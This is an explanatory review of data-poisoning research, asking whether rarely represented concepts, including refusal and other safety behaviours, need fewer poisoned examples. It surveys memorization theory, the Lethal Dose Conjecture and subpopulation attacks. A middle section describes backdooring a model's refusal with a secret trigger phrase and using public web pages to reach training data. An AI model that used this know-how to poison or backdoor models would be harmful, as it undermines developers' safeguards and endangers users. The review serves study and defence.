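# Are rare concepts in training data easier to poison, and are safety behaviours among them?

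## What is a sparse concept, and what does it mean to poison one?

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Such models get nearly all their behaviour from examples, so anyone who supplies some of the examples has some influence over that behaviour. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, learn from labelled photographs or emails; image generators learn from captioned pictures, and language models learn from text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

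Training sets have since grown to billions of documents, but a model learns each concept from only some of them. A concept is anything that a user can ask a model about, or ask it to do, and that the model learns from an identifiable set of examples, such as what a dog looks like, when a company was founded, or how to respond to a dangerous request. A concept with few such examples is sparse, or rare. An attacker who targets only that concept may have to contend with only those few examples, so a few hundred bad documents could have an effect even among billions.

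### The stages of training

Most companies keep their training data private, so the clearest view of training comes from fully open models, whose makers publish the data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such family, built at the Allen Institute for AI.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads a large body of general text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each position, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. The Olmo 3 mix held 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 76% of the tokens, and academic PDFs, computer code and mathematical pages made up most of the rest. The team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and used automatic filters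 to remove spam, fragments and duplicates, but what remained was still too much for anyone to read. In principle, anyone who publishes a web page can contribute to a corpus like this, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats the public web as the attacker's route into the training data.

The model then went through a shorter run, usually called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Much of this material is synthetic, meaning that another model generated it, but some of it reworks Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles, so text written by strangers still gets in indirectly. Further training taught the model to handle long documents.

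Post-training is everything that turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of examples, and in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate sample answers to sample requests. The set for the smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models held about 2.27 million examples. The prompts came largely from other open datasets, including a collection of real users' chats, and models from other developers, such as DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers. The next step, preference tuning, trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), which sorts the poisoning literature by training stage, describes this preference data as produced by human annotators. Ettinger and colleagues instead paired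 a strong model's answers with those of a much weaker one, for 200,000 prompts.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a checking program or another model scores them. Outsiders have less text to contribute at this stage, but they may still be able to supply prompts or, where people rate the answers, ratings. NIST notes that fine-tuning and learning from human feedback may both draw on large numbers of human participants. Outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could infiltrate them, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of tampering with web content.

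This sequence is now conventional. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same steps for a model from the chipmaker AMD, from pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens to reinforcement learning. The amount of data varies enormously between stages. Two hundred bad examples would be about one in 19 million of the Olmo 3 pretraining documents, but one in 11,000 of the fine-tuning examples.

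### Kinds of poisoning

A poison is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. An example that nobody has tampered with is clean. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Most of the literature treats poisoning as an attack, but *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes its method for image generators as a deterrent that artists and publishers could use against companies that scrape their work without permission.

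Attackers differ in what they want to damage and what they want to leave alone. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) bases its definitions on this contrast, dividing a model's possible inputs into a target set, on which the attacker wants performance to fall, and a collateral set, on which the attacker wants it to stay the same.

An availability attack aims to cause general damage, such as making a spam filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off, so it has no collateral set. In a targeted attack, as Jagielski and colleagues use the term, the target is a handful of specific inputs and the collateral set is everything else. They introduced the subpopulation attack, which lies between the two. It aims to affect a whole group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, while sparing the rest. "Targeted poisoning" also has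 a broader and more convenient meaning, which covers any attempt to change one concept, fact or group of inputs while leaving the rest of the model intact.

A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on a photograph or a particular phrase in a prompt. Its collateral set is every ordinary input, and its target set is those same inputs with the trigger added. Since the model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

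Both kinds of attack can affect safety. Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests that its training treats as harmful. Poisoning it to comply whenever a secret phrase appears creates a backdoor. Making it refuse less often for everyone is targeted poisoning of refusal itself. This is harder because the poisoned examples must counteract the developer's clean examples of refusal, whereas a newly invented trigger phrase has few or no clean examples to counteract.

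Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The number of poisons needed depends on the success rate chosen as the target, which varies between studies.

### Concept density and the long tail

Concept density is the number of training examples that bear on a concept, either as a plain count or as a share of the training set. A few concepts appear very often and most appear rarely, a pattern known as the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of the tail in the research they surveyed. They divide the tail into four overlapping regions: languages and dialects with little text online, cultures with a small digital presence, specialist fields such as rare diseases and local statutes, and events that are very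 recent or long forgotten. They consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the tail.

Sparsity is also relative. If 0.01% of the Olmo 3 pretraining documents were about a concept, that would still be roughly 387,000 documents.

Counting how often a word occurs can overstate or understate a concept's density in training data. Many documents that contain "mercury" have nothing to do with the planet, and many teach a model about dogs while mentioning only puppies, terriers or wolves. Shan and colleagues therefore made two counts for each concept in a large set of captioned images. The first included only captions containing the word, and the second added captions with related words, which raised "neon" from 0.024% of the images to 0.93%. If examples of related things also make a concept harder to poison, the second count is a better measure of how much data a poison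 has to overcome.

Facts raise a further difficulty because a fact relates two things, so a particular fact about a famous poet may still be rare. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many pretraining documents could have taught a model the answer to a given trivia question. For the question of where Dante was born, it counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting mentions of only one of the two terms worked tolerably well for common facts. But when a question's two terms occurred together in fewer than five documents, the single counts did not correlate with whether models answered correctly.

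Even the paired count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no help. Any published density is therefore an estimate, and its error can be large.

Behaviours are even harder to count, because no characteristic word identifies them. A training example in which an assistant declines to explain how to make a poison gas counts as refusal even if the word "refuse" never appears in it. It is less clear whether a newspaper article about the harm such gas has done should also count.

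### Three measures of a poison's size

Take an invented case. A corpus holds 1 billion documents, of which 2,000 are clean documents about some concept, and an attacker adds 200 poisons aimed at that concept. There are three ways to state the size of the attack:

- The poison count is the absolute number of poisons, 200.
- The poison share is their fraction of the whole training set, 200 divided by 1 billion, or 0.00002%.
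- The poison-to-concept ratio is the number of poisons divided by the clean examples of the concept under attack, 200 divided by 2,000, or 10%.

These numbers describe the same attack, but it sounds negligible or substantial depending on which one a writer reports. Any uncertainty in the density also makes the ratio uncertain. If 18,000 more documents on related subjects help to teach the concept, the denominator becomes 20,000 and the ratio drops to 1%.

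The choice of measure matters most when conditions change. Suppose 200 poisons are just enough in the case above. The table gives the number an attacker would need in other cases, depending on which of the three quantities determines success.

| Case | Corpus | Clean documents on the concept | Needed if the count governs | Needed if the share governs | Needed if the ratio governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
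| Starting point | 1 billion | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Larger corpus, concept unchanged | 10 billion | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Larger corpus, concept grows in step | 10 billion | 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Same corpus, commoner concept | 1 billion | 20,000 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

When a developer collects more of every kind of data, examples of the concept increase in proportion to the corpus, so share and ratio predict the same result. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the number of concept examples and the size of the corpus separately.

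For years, researchers mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that availability and backdoor attacks required a relatively large fraction of it, such as 10% or 20%. Ten percent of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would be 387 million documents, which no ordinary attacker could supply. Souly and colleagues argued that the number of poisoned documents matters instead, after finding that 250 planted a backdoor equally well in models trained on very different amounts of clean data. That result is not evidence against the ratio, because the clean data they added contained almost nothing about the trigger, as in the table's second row.

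### The hypothesis

The idea that rare concepts are easy to poison has two parts, and they need separate evidence.

The first, a claim about scaling, is that the number of poisons needed rises with the number of clean examples of the targeted concept, not with the size of the whole corpus. Shan and colleagues argued that to corrupt one concept in an image generator, an attacker need only offset the clean data for that concept and closely related concepts, which is a tiny portion of the training data. NIST similarly describes subpopulation attacks on classifiers as needing a small number of poisons "proportional to the subpopulation size". The strong form of the claim is that the number of poisons needed is proportional to the number of clean examples, while a weaker form is that it rises more slowly.

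The second part is a claim about safety: refusal and other safety behaviours are sparse in this sense, and are therefore cheap to poison.

The claim about safety does not follow from the claim about scaling, because refusal may not be sparse. Someone first has to decide which training examples count as refusal and how many there are, and ordinary text about harm, law and courtesy may also support the behaviour. A rule that holds for pictures of dogs also may not hold for refusal, which a model must apply across thousands of unrelated subjects. That breadth might make refusal harder to poison than a single fact, or easier if all those refusals depend on something shared that a few examples can shift. Even if a small number of poisons were enough, that would not by itself show that safety behaviours are unusually vulnerable, because a harmless concept with equally few clean examples might be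 just as easy to poison.

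## Why should a rare concept need fewer poisons?

The claim about scaling needs a mechanism, because it is not obvious why a billion clean documents on other subjects would fail to protect a concept that appears in only a few. Research on memorization helps explain why a model tends to learn a rare example even when it is false. Separate theoretical work relates the number of poisons a training set can tolerate to the amount of clean data a learner needs.

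### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019) pointed out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that neural networks trained to classify images or text typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, often while getting only 50–80% of new examples right. The same methods can fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, even when every label is random. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. In classical learning theory, this is a fault, because fitting a wrong label or a highly unusual example makes a model more complicated without improving its answers on anything else. A well-tuned learner should therefore ignore such examples.

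In Feldman's explanation, a class such as "bird" is a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, most of them rare, which differ in species, camera angle and background. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. The rest of the data often doesn't determine the label of such a singleton, so the learner must either fit the given label or guess. Fitting the label improves accuracy if the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all inputs, because more examples of it will appear when the model is in use. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, the label will almost never matter. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner that ignores the useless singletons will ignore the useful ones too.

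Feldman defines the memorization of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because that example was in the training set.

A learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the number of singletons it gets wrong. A singleton is a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman computed this for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 possible items and n = 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are then singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error.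 In a problem with ten classes, where the best achievable error is about 15%, failing to fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points. This increase nearly disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency close to 1/n, so the argument depends on the long tail.

By the same reasoning, a learner should accept even a false label if the example is the only one of its kind, provided that labels are usually right. When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the true label from them, so memorizing the false one is unnecessary and may do harm. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, says that mislabelled examples look statistically just like useful examples of rare groups during training.

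Feldman's argument is about honest errors, but it extends naturally to poisoning. A false example contradicts many others if its subject is common, but may contradict none if its subject is rare. The weak point of this extension is the assumption that labels are usually right. In Feldman's theorem, a learner loses less by not fitting a singleton when it is less confident in the label, so a learner with good reason to expect tampering among rare examples would lose less by discounting them. Ordinary training does not make this adjustment.

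Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% samples of each dataset and compared the models that had seen a given example with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing those examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

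They also searched for pairs in which a memorized training image strongly affected the model's answer on a test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, removing the influential training images cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%.

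If one true example can decide how a model classifies a test image, one false example probably can too. But Feldman and Zhang removed true examples and did not add false ones, so their experiment shows only that some test images depend on a single training example. These images made up 2.9% of the ImageNet test set, and the highest influence scores almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, yielded only 35 pairs of a training example and a test image that depended on it.

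### How many exposures a fact needs

An image classifier may learn a label from one example, but a language model usually needs several exposures to learn a fact. Exposures are hard to count in natural text, so researchers invent people or companies, write short texts about them, and control how often each one appears in training.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much knowledge GPT-2-style models stored from biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven of every eight training tokens were irrelevant text, models trained on each fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much as they did without that text. These figures measure total capacity in models given as many facts as they could hold, so they do not show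 the minimum number of exposures needed to store a single fact.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to that minimum. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of 1 billion tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Its small models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to about 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts, each reworded in many ways, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less than the one before.

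The amount of surrounding data can also matter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed a large set of biographies into web text in different proportions. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from them, even after about 200 exposures to each. At 40%, a model of the same size reached 80% accuracy in a shorter run, which works out at about 100 exposures each. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing at 20%, even after 3,000 exposures.

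Gu and colleagues explain this by model capacity. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error most, so a model with limited capacity stores a fact only if it is frequent enough compared with everything else in the data. The number of poisons is therefore not all that matters in a small model, where the same number of exposures can succeed or fail depending on their share of the data. But the share needed falls as models grow, following a power law, so the effect should be weaker in large models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar trade-off between size and frequency in existing models. They tested 38 models on scholarly references, and among 16 of them, parameter count and the topic's frequency in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall.

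Frequency predicts much less in some settings. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on hospital discharge summaries and then tried to extract the names in them. A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they recovered it. The names were irrelevant to the task, and the team suspects that a detail's context and usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

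The model also has to learn a poison, so these results suggest that the poison-to-concept ratio stops being informative below some minimum number of documents. A small language model that has seen three documents about a company has probably not retained their content. It would probably not retain three contrary documents either, although the ratio would be one to one. Changing its answer reliably might take tens of documents.

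*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) found that models memorize frequent text more readily than rare text, which seems at first to contradict Feldman. Zhang and Emami sorted passages from the training data into three equal groups by how common their tokens were, gave models the start of each passage, and measured how badly the models predicted the rest. Under ordinary training, this error averaged 32.4 for the most common group and 36.8 for the rarest. When they changed the training objective to put more pressure on the model to memorize, the error fell by 7.1 on rare passages and 5.2 on common ones, but remained higher on rare passages.

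The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhang and Emami measured how well a model predicts a passage, whatever the reason. A passage made of common words may be easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, because thousands of other passages contain the same patterns. Feldman's score counts only the improvement from having seen that particular example, which could be close to zero for such a passage. Feldman's claim is also about which examples a learner must memorize to be accurate, and these need not be the easiest to memorize. For an attacker, the scarcity of text on a rare subject may therefore make a poison hard for the model to learn, but it also makes it hard for the model to learn the clean information that the poison has to overcome.

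### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Memorization explains why a model might learn a false example that nothing contradicts, but not how many poisons an attacker needs once clean examples contradict them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general answer. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean samples to predict a given input correctly. The conjecture is that, in a training set of N samples, no defence can protect that prediction against more than about N/n poisons. The formal version gives the limit as Θ(N/n), or N/n times a constant that the conjecture does not specify.

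Intuitively, if N/n of the N samples are poisons, n samples drawn at random will contain one poison on average, so a learner that needs n clean samples can no longer rely on getting them. The conjecture applies to each input separately, so the same training set may be robust on an easy question but not on a hard one.

Rarity matters because it affects n. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a simple problem they call instance memorization. There are m equally common inputs, and each has its own label, which can't be inferred from the labels of the others. Except by luck, a learner can therefore label a target input correctly only if it has seen that input. Each random sample is the target with probability 1/m, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, which is about 63% when n equals m. The learner therefore needs roughly m samples, so N/n is roughly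 N/m, which is also the expected number of times the target appears among N samples. In this problem, the number of poisons a defence can tolerate is therefore about the number of clean examples of the target.

That many changes are enough because an attacker who can delete data can remove every example of the target, which takes about N/m deletions, and leave the learner to guess. If there are two possible labels, an attacker who can only add data can insert as many wrongly labelled copies of the target as there are correct ones. A learner with no prior preference between the labels then has equal evidence for both and no way to choose.

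Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument about two possible worlds that differ only in one fact, which appears in a fraction p of all documents. A learner that sees far fewer than 1/p documents will probably not see the fact, so it cannot tell which world it is in. An attacker who alters about pN documents in a set of N can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. The product pN is again the number of clean documents about the fact.

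In a training set of 1 million samples, one concept might appear once in every 1,000 samples and another once in every 100,000. The first two rows of the table show what the conjecture implies for these concepts, leaving out the unknown constant. The other rows show what it implies for the rarer concept in a training set ten times as large.

| Training set (N) | Frequency of the concept | Samples needed to learn it (n) | Expected clean examples | Poisons tolerated (about N/n) |
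|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million, with the concept growing in proportion | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 million, with nothing new about the concept | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 10 | 10 |

The rare concept tolerates a hundredth as many poisons as the common one. In the last row, the extra 9 million samples don't protect the rare concept, because they make the training set ten times larger but the concept ten times rarer. The table is an illustration, not a result from the paper, whose instance-memorization proof requires all inputs to be equally common.

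### When examples pool together

In instance memorization, one example gives no information about any other. The paper's second worked case, bijection uncovering, is the opposite extreme. There are k kinds of input and k labels, with exactly one label for each kind. Wang and colleagues describe this as classification by a model with perfect features, meaning that it can already tell which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. The learner needs about k samples, and the training set tolerates about N/k poisons.

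The formula has the same form, but rarity is now measured for the whole group instead of the single input. Suppose a million samples cover 100,000 different photographs in ten equal classes. If the model must memorize each photograph separately, about ten poisons are enough to change its answer on one of them. If it already groups the photographs correctly, every example in the class helps to establish the label, and the attacker needs about 100,000 poisons.

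Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. A model that has learned general features of animals can recognize an unfamiliar breed as a dog, but it can't use those features to work out what year a particular kennel opened. Poisoning should therefore be easier for a fact that a model can learn only from documents that state it than for a category with a recognizable look, even if both appear in the same number of documents.

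### Chance in the number of clean examples

The conjecture concerns averages, but Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a mathematical model in which the numbers of clean and poisoned examples vary by chance. The model is a linear regression with P coordinates, which can be thought of as P separate things to learn. Each of D training examples lands on one coordinate, chosen uniformly at random, and is a poison with probability ε. When P and D are large, the numbers of clean and poisoned examples on any one coordinate approach independent Poisson distributions, the standard distributions for counts of rare random events, with means (1 − ε)D/P and εD/P. The regression learns about a coordinate only from the examples that land there, so clean examples elsewhere do not protect that coordinate.

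When examples are scarce, a coordinate is more likely to receive at least one poison and no clean examples, even if the poison share stays the same. If 1% of examples are poisons and each coordinate receives ten examples on average, the chance of this is about 5 in a million. If the average is one example, the chance is about 3,700 in a million.

The model's poisons scatter at random and its coordinates are all equally common, so it does not describe a targeted attack. As an illustration only, suppose the coordinates differ in frequency and the attacker aims every poison at one of them. If that coordinate has 10 clean examples on average, 15 poisons will equal or outnumber them about 95% of the time. If it has 1,000 on average, the attacker would need about 1,050 poisons for the same odds. The rare target takes far fewer poisons, but an attacker who does not know the exact number of clean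 examples needs a proportionally larger margin for the rare target.

Halder and colleagues studied the general loss of quality. In their language-model experiments, they measured how much perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on clean data. They state that they did not measure the success of any targeted attack, and they used a larger share of poisoned data than studies of such attacks do.

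Their main theoretical result is that damage grows as a power of the poison share ε, with an exponent that depends on how much data there is per coordinate. If that amount stays fixed, the exponent is q/(q + 2), where q describes the tail of the clean data and a smaller q means more extreme values. If data first becomes plentiful, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, these exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. Low poison shares therefore do relatively more harm where data is scarce, which is consistent with the hypothesis about rare concepts but doesn't test it.

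### Limits of the theory

The Lethal Dose Conjecture describes the best possible defence against a very capable attacker, so N/n does not predict how many poisons an actual attack needs. Ordinary training has no special defence and may fail with fewer. But the attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as insert them. Someone who publishes web pages can only add documents, and may need more. Some existing defences train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote. Wang and colleagues show that, if the conjecture is true, these defences come within a constant factor of the bound when they use the most data-efficient learner.

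The constant is unknown. If it were ten, the rare concept in the table would tolerate about 100 poisons, and if it were a tenth, only one. The hundredfold difference between the two concepts holds only if the constant is the same for both, which nothing guarantees. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for the two cases above and for some idealized problems in which each class of data follows a bell curve. All of these are classification problems, and none resembles generating text with a language model.

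In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the conjecture's n is usually unknown and hard to determine, and that the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of attackers who can only insert data and want to cause general damage. In their experiments on linear classifiers, a poison share of 3% raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, but by over 30 points on a set of Enron emails. They trace much of the difference to how well separated the classes are and how much the examples within each class vary. These attacks targeted overall accuracy, so they do not test the prediction about rare concepts, but they show that robustness depends on more than the amount of data.

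Perhaps the largest uncertainty is how much clean data about related concepts protects a concept from poisoning. Even if each related document gave only 1% as much protection as a clean document about the concept itself, 10,000 of them would protect it as well as 100 more direct ones.

But borrowing is not automatic. Gaber and colleagues measured how much a language model gains from reading a fact in one language when it has to answer in another. For English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question in a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much at 7 billion. They then trained models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and found no transfer. When they tied together half of the internal representation of each matching pair of tokens, the value of an exposure in the other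 copy rose to 83%. How much a concept's neighbours protect it may therefore depend on whether the model represents them in a shared way, which can't be determined by counting documents.

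## Does the prediction hold in classifiers and image generators?

Classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can poison the same dataset hundreds of times and compare the effects on different parts of it. If the claim about scaling is right, a group of inputs with few clean examples should need few poisons. Experiments on classifiers support this only in part, because a group's size matters less than how the model separates the group from its neighbours. Experiments on image generators support it more strongly, but the number of clean examples alone cannot explain one of their results.

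### Attacks on one group of inputs

Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attack damages a model's answers on one group of inputs and spares the rest. They define the group with a filter function that returns 1 for an input in the group and 0 for any other. The target damage is the rise in the error rate on unseen inputs in the group, and the collateral damage is the rise on unseen inputs outside it.

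Jagielski and colleagues chose groups in two ways. The first used annotations, such as a person's education, race and gender. The second divided the data into about 100 clusters of inputs that a trained network represented similarly. The simplest poisons were extra examples from the group with a wrong label. The experiments set the poison-to-concept ratio, here the number of poisons per clean example in the group, at 0.5, 1 or 2.

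On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 126 poisons among 25,000 clean training images cut accuracy on one cluster by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, where the model classified faces by gender, 29 poisons among 7,000 images cut accuracy on one cluster by 50 points. Film reviews were harder to attack. A fully fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, lost at most 5 points on any group at a ratio of 0.5, but up to 51 points at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1, average collateral damage was under 3 points on every dataset.

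In the two image attacks, poisons amounted to only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the clean training data. The attacker generally needed about as many poisons as there were clean examples in the targeted group, so these shares were small only because the groups were small. The figures also describe the most exposed groups rather than typical ones, since Jagielski and colleagues reported damage for the one, five or ten worst-hit groups.

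An attack on a single input can work with a much smaller share of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed a model's label for one chosen photograph 60% of the time.

### When no automatic defence can work

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no learner can resist these attacks. The data must consist of k non-overlapping groups that the learner can tell apart, with two possible labels. The learner must give each group the label that is more common among that group's training examples, ignoring all other data. They call such a learner locally dependent.

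If a training set of n examples is divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. The attacker adds a wrongly labelled copy of every example in that group. The group's labels are then evenly split, and the finished dataset contains no information about which half is genuine. So with at most n/k poisons, the attacker ensures that the learner cannot be relied on to return its original answer more than half the time.

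A second version of the theorem gives a tighter limit when the groups differ in size. If the smallest group makes up a fraction w of the distribution, fewer than 2wn poisons are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). Suppose there are 1,000 examples in five groups, the smallest making up 1% of the data. The first version guarantees only that 200 poisons are enough, while the second lowers this to 20, with a probability above 99%.

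The number of poisons is again close to the number of clean examples of the target, as in the simplest case of the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The strong form of the claim about scaling therefore holds for learners of this kind. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from the smallest group to groups of any size.

Real networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Feldman showed that some simple methods, such as classifying an input by its nearest neighbours, do satisfy them, and suggested from experiments that neural networks do too. But in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, even two poisons for every clean example never reduced a group's accuracy to zero, and some groups' accuracy barely changed. Networks evidently also learn from examples outside the group. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A person with carefully labelled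 test examples from the group could notice the damage, but would first have to know which group to check.

The existing defences that Jagielski and colleagues tried gave inconsistent results. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly discards the training examples that the model fits worst. It eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy on one group of faces but increased the loss on another from 24 to 26 points. They illustrated the likely reason with a small artificial dataset in which 30 poisons outnumbered the 20 genuine examples of a group. The model fitted the poisons better than the genuine examples, so TRIM removed the genuine examples instead.

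### How much group size explains

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tested whether smaller groups need fewer poisons. For each group, they looked for the smallest set of poisons that would make a linear classifier misclassify half of it. They did this for 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in UCI Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used more efficient attacks than simple relabelling and measured difficulty as the number of poisons divided by the size of the clean training set.

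Group size did not correlate significantly with difficulty. Within a dataset of fixed size, the difficulty measure is proportional to the poison count, so larger groups should have scored higher if the scaling claim were true. The clean model's accuracy on a group did not predict difficulty either.

The factor that did predict it depends on the rest of the data. Among models that misclassify at least half of the group, Rose and colleagues took the one that best fits the clean training data and compared its loss (a measure of how badly a model fits data) with that of the clean model. If the difference is small, the classifier can get the group wrong without getting much else wrong, so the attacker has few clean examples to outweigh. If the difference is large, changing the answer for the group would also make the classifier get nearby examples wrong, so the attacker needs enough poisons to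 outweigh those examples too.

The overlap between the two classes across the whole dataset also mattered. Where they overlapped heavily, most groups were easy to attack, and in one such dataset, attacking the hardest of the groups shown required poisons equal to 3.5% of the training data. In a dataset with well-separated classes, attacks required between just over 5% and just under 36%. Similar groups could also differ widely in UCI Adult. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking the group recorded as "not in family" required poisons equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100, while attacking the group recorded as "unmarried" required only 2%, or about 300. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

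One reason for these differences is the number of nearby examples that already have the label the attacker wants. Among selected groups of similar size, those in which more people with the same traits earned over $50,000 were generally easier to shift to that label. However, groups with similar proportions of high earners still varied considerably in how easy they were to shift.

A linear classifier, however, is a poor test of whether rarity makes poisoning easier. It draws one flat boundary through all the data, so it cannot memorize an exception for a small group without moving the boundary for the rest. The memorization argument applies to models with enough capacity to learn rare examples separately. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to more complex models.

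Gupta and colleagues tested such models in 1,626 poisoning runs on three datasets: UCI Adult; CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs; and CivilComments, a set of internet comments to be classified as toxic or not. They defined groups by annotations and changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. With two poisoned examples for every clean one, average damage was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, by 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on CivilComments and 22% on CelebA. This fits the idea that larger models learn more separate rules for small groups. Jagielski and colleagues had also suggested this after finding that their larger models were generally easier to attack.

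Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. One such group in CivilComments was 314 nontoxic comments that annotators had labelled "buddhist". At a ratio of 2, the smallest BERT model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on this group and a larger one lost 82. On the largest groups, the damage was about the same for models of every size.

Gupta and colleagues also found that small groups were the hardest to poison, which seems to contradict the hypothesis directly. At a ratio of 2, average damage was 48 points on the group with 314 comments and 79 points on a group with 5,541. On the smallest groups, it averaged only 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA.

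These experiments held the ratio fixed, however, so a large group received many more poisons than a small one. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, a ratio of 2 means about 209 changed labels in the smaller of those two groups and about 3,694 in the larger. If the number of poisons needed were strictly proportional to the number of clean examples, the damage should have been equal in both groups. The larger group was damaged more, which suggests that a small group needs a higher ratio. This does not show that a small group needs more poisons, because they did not test 209 changed labels in the larger group, where those would be only about 4% of the examples.

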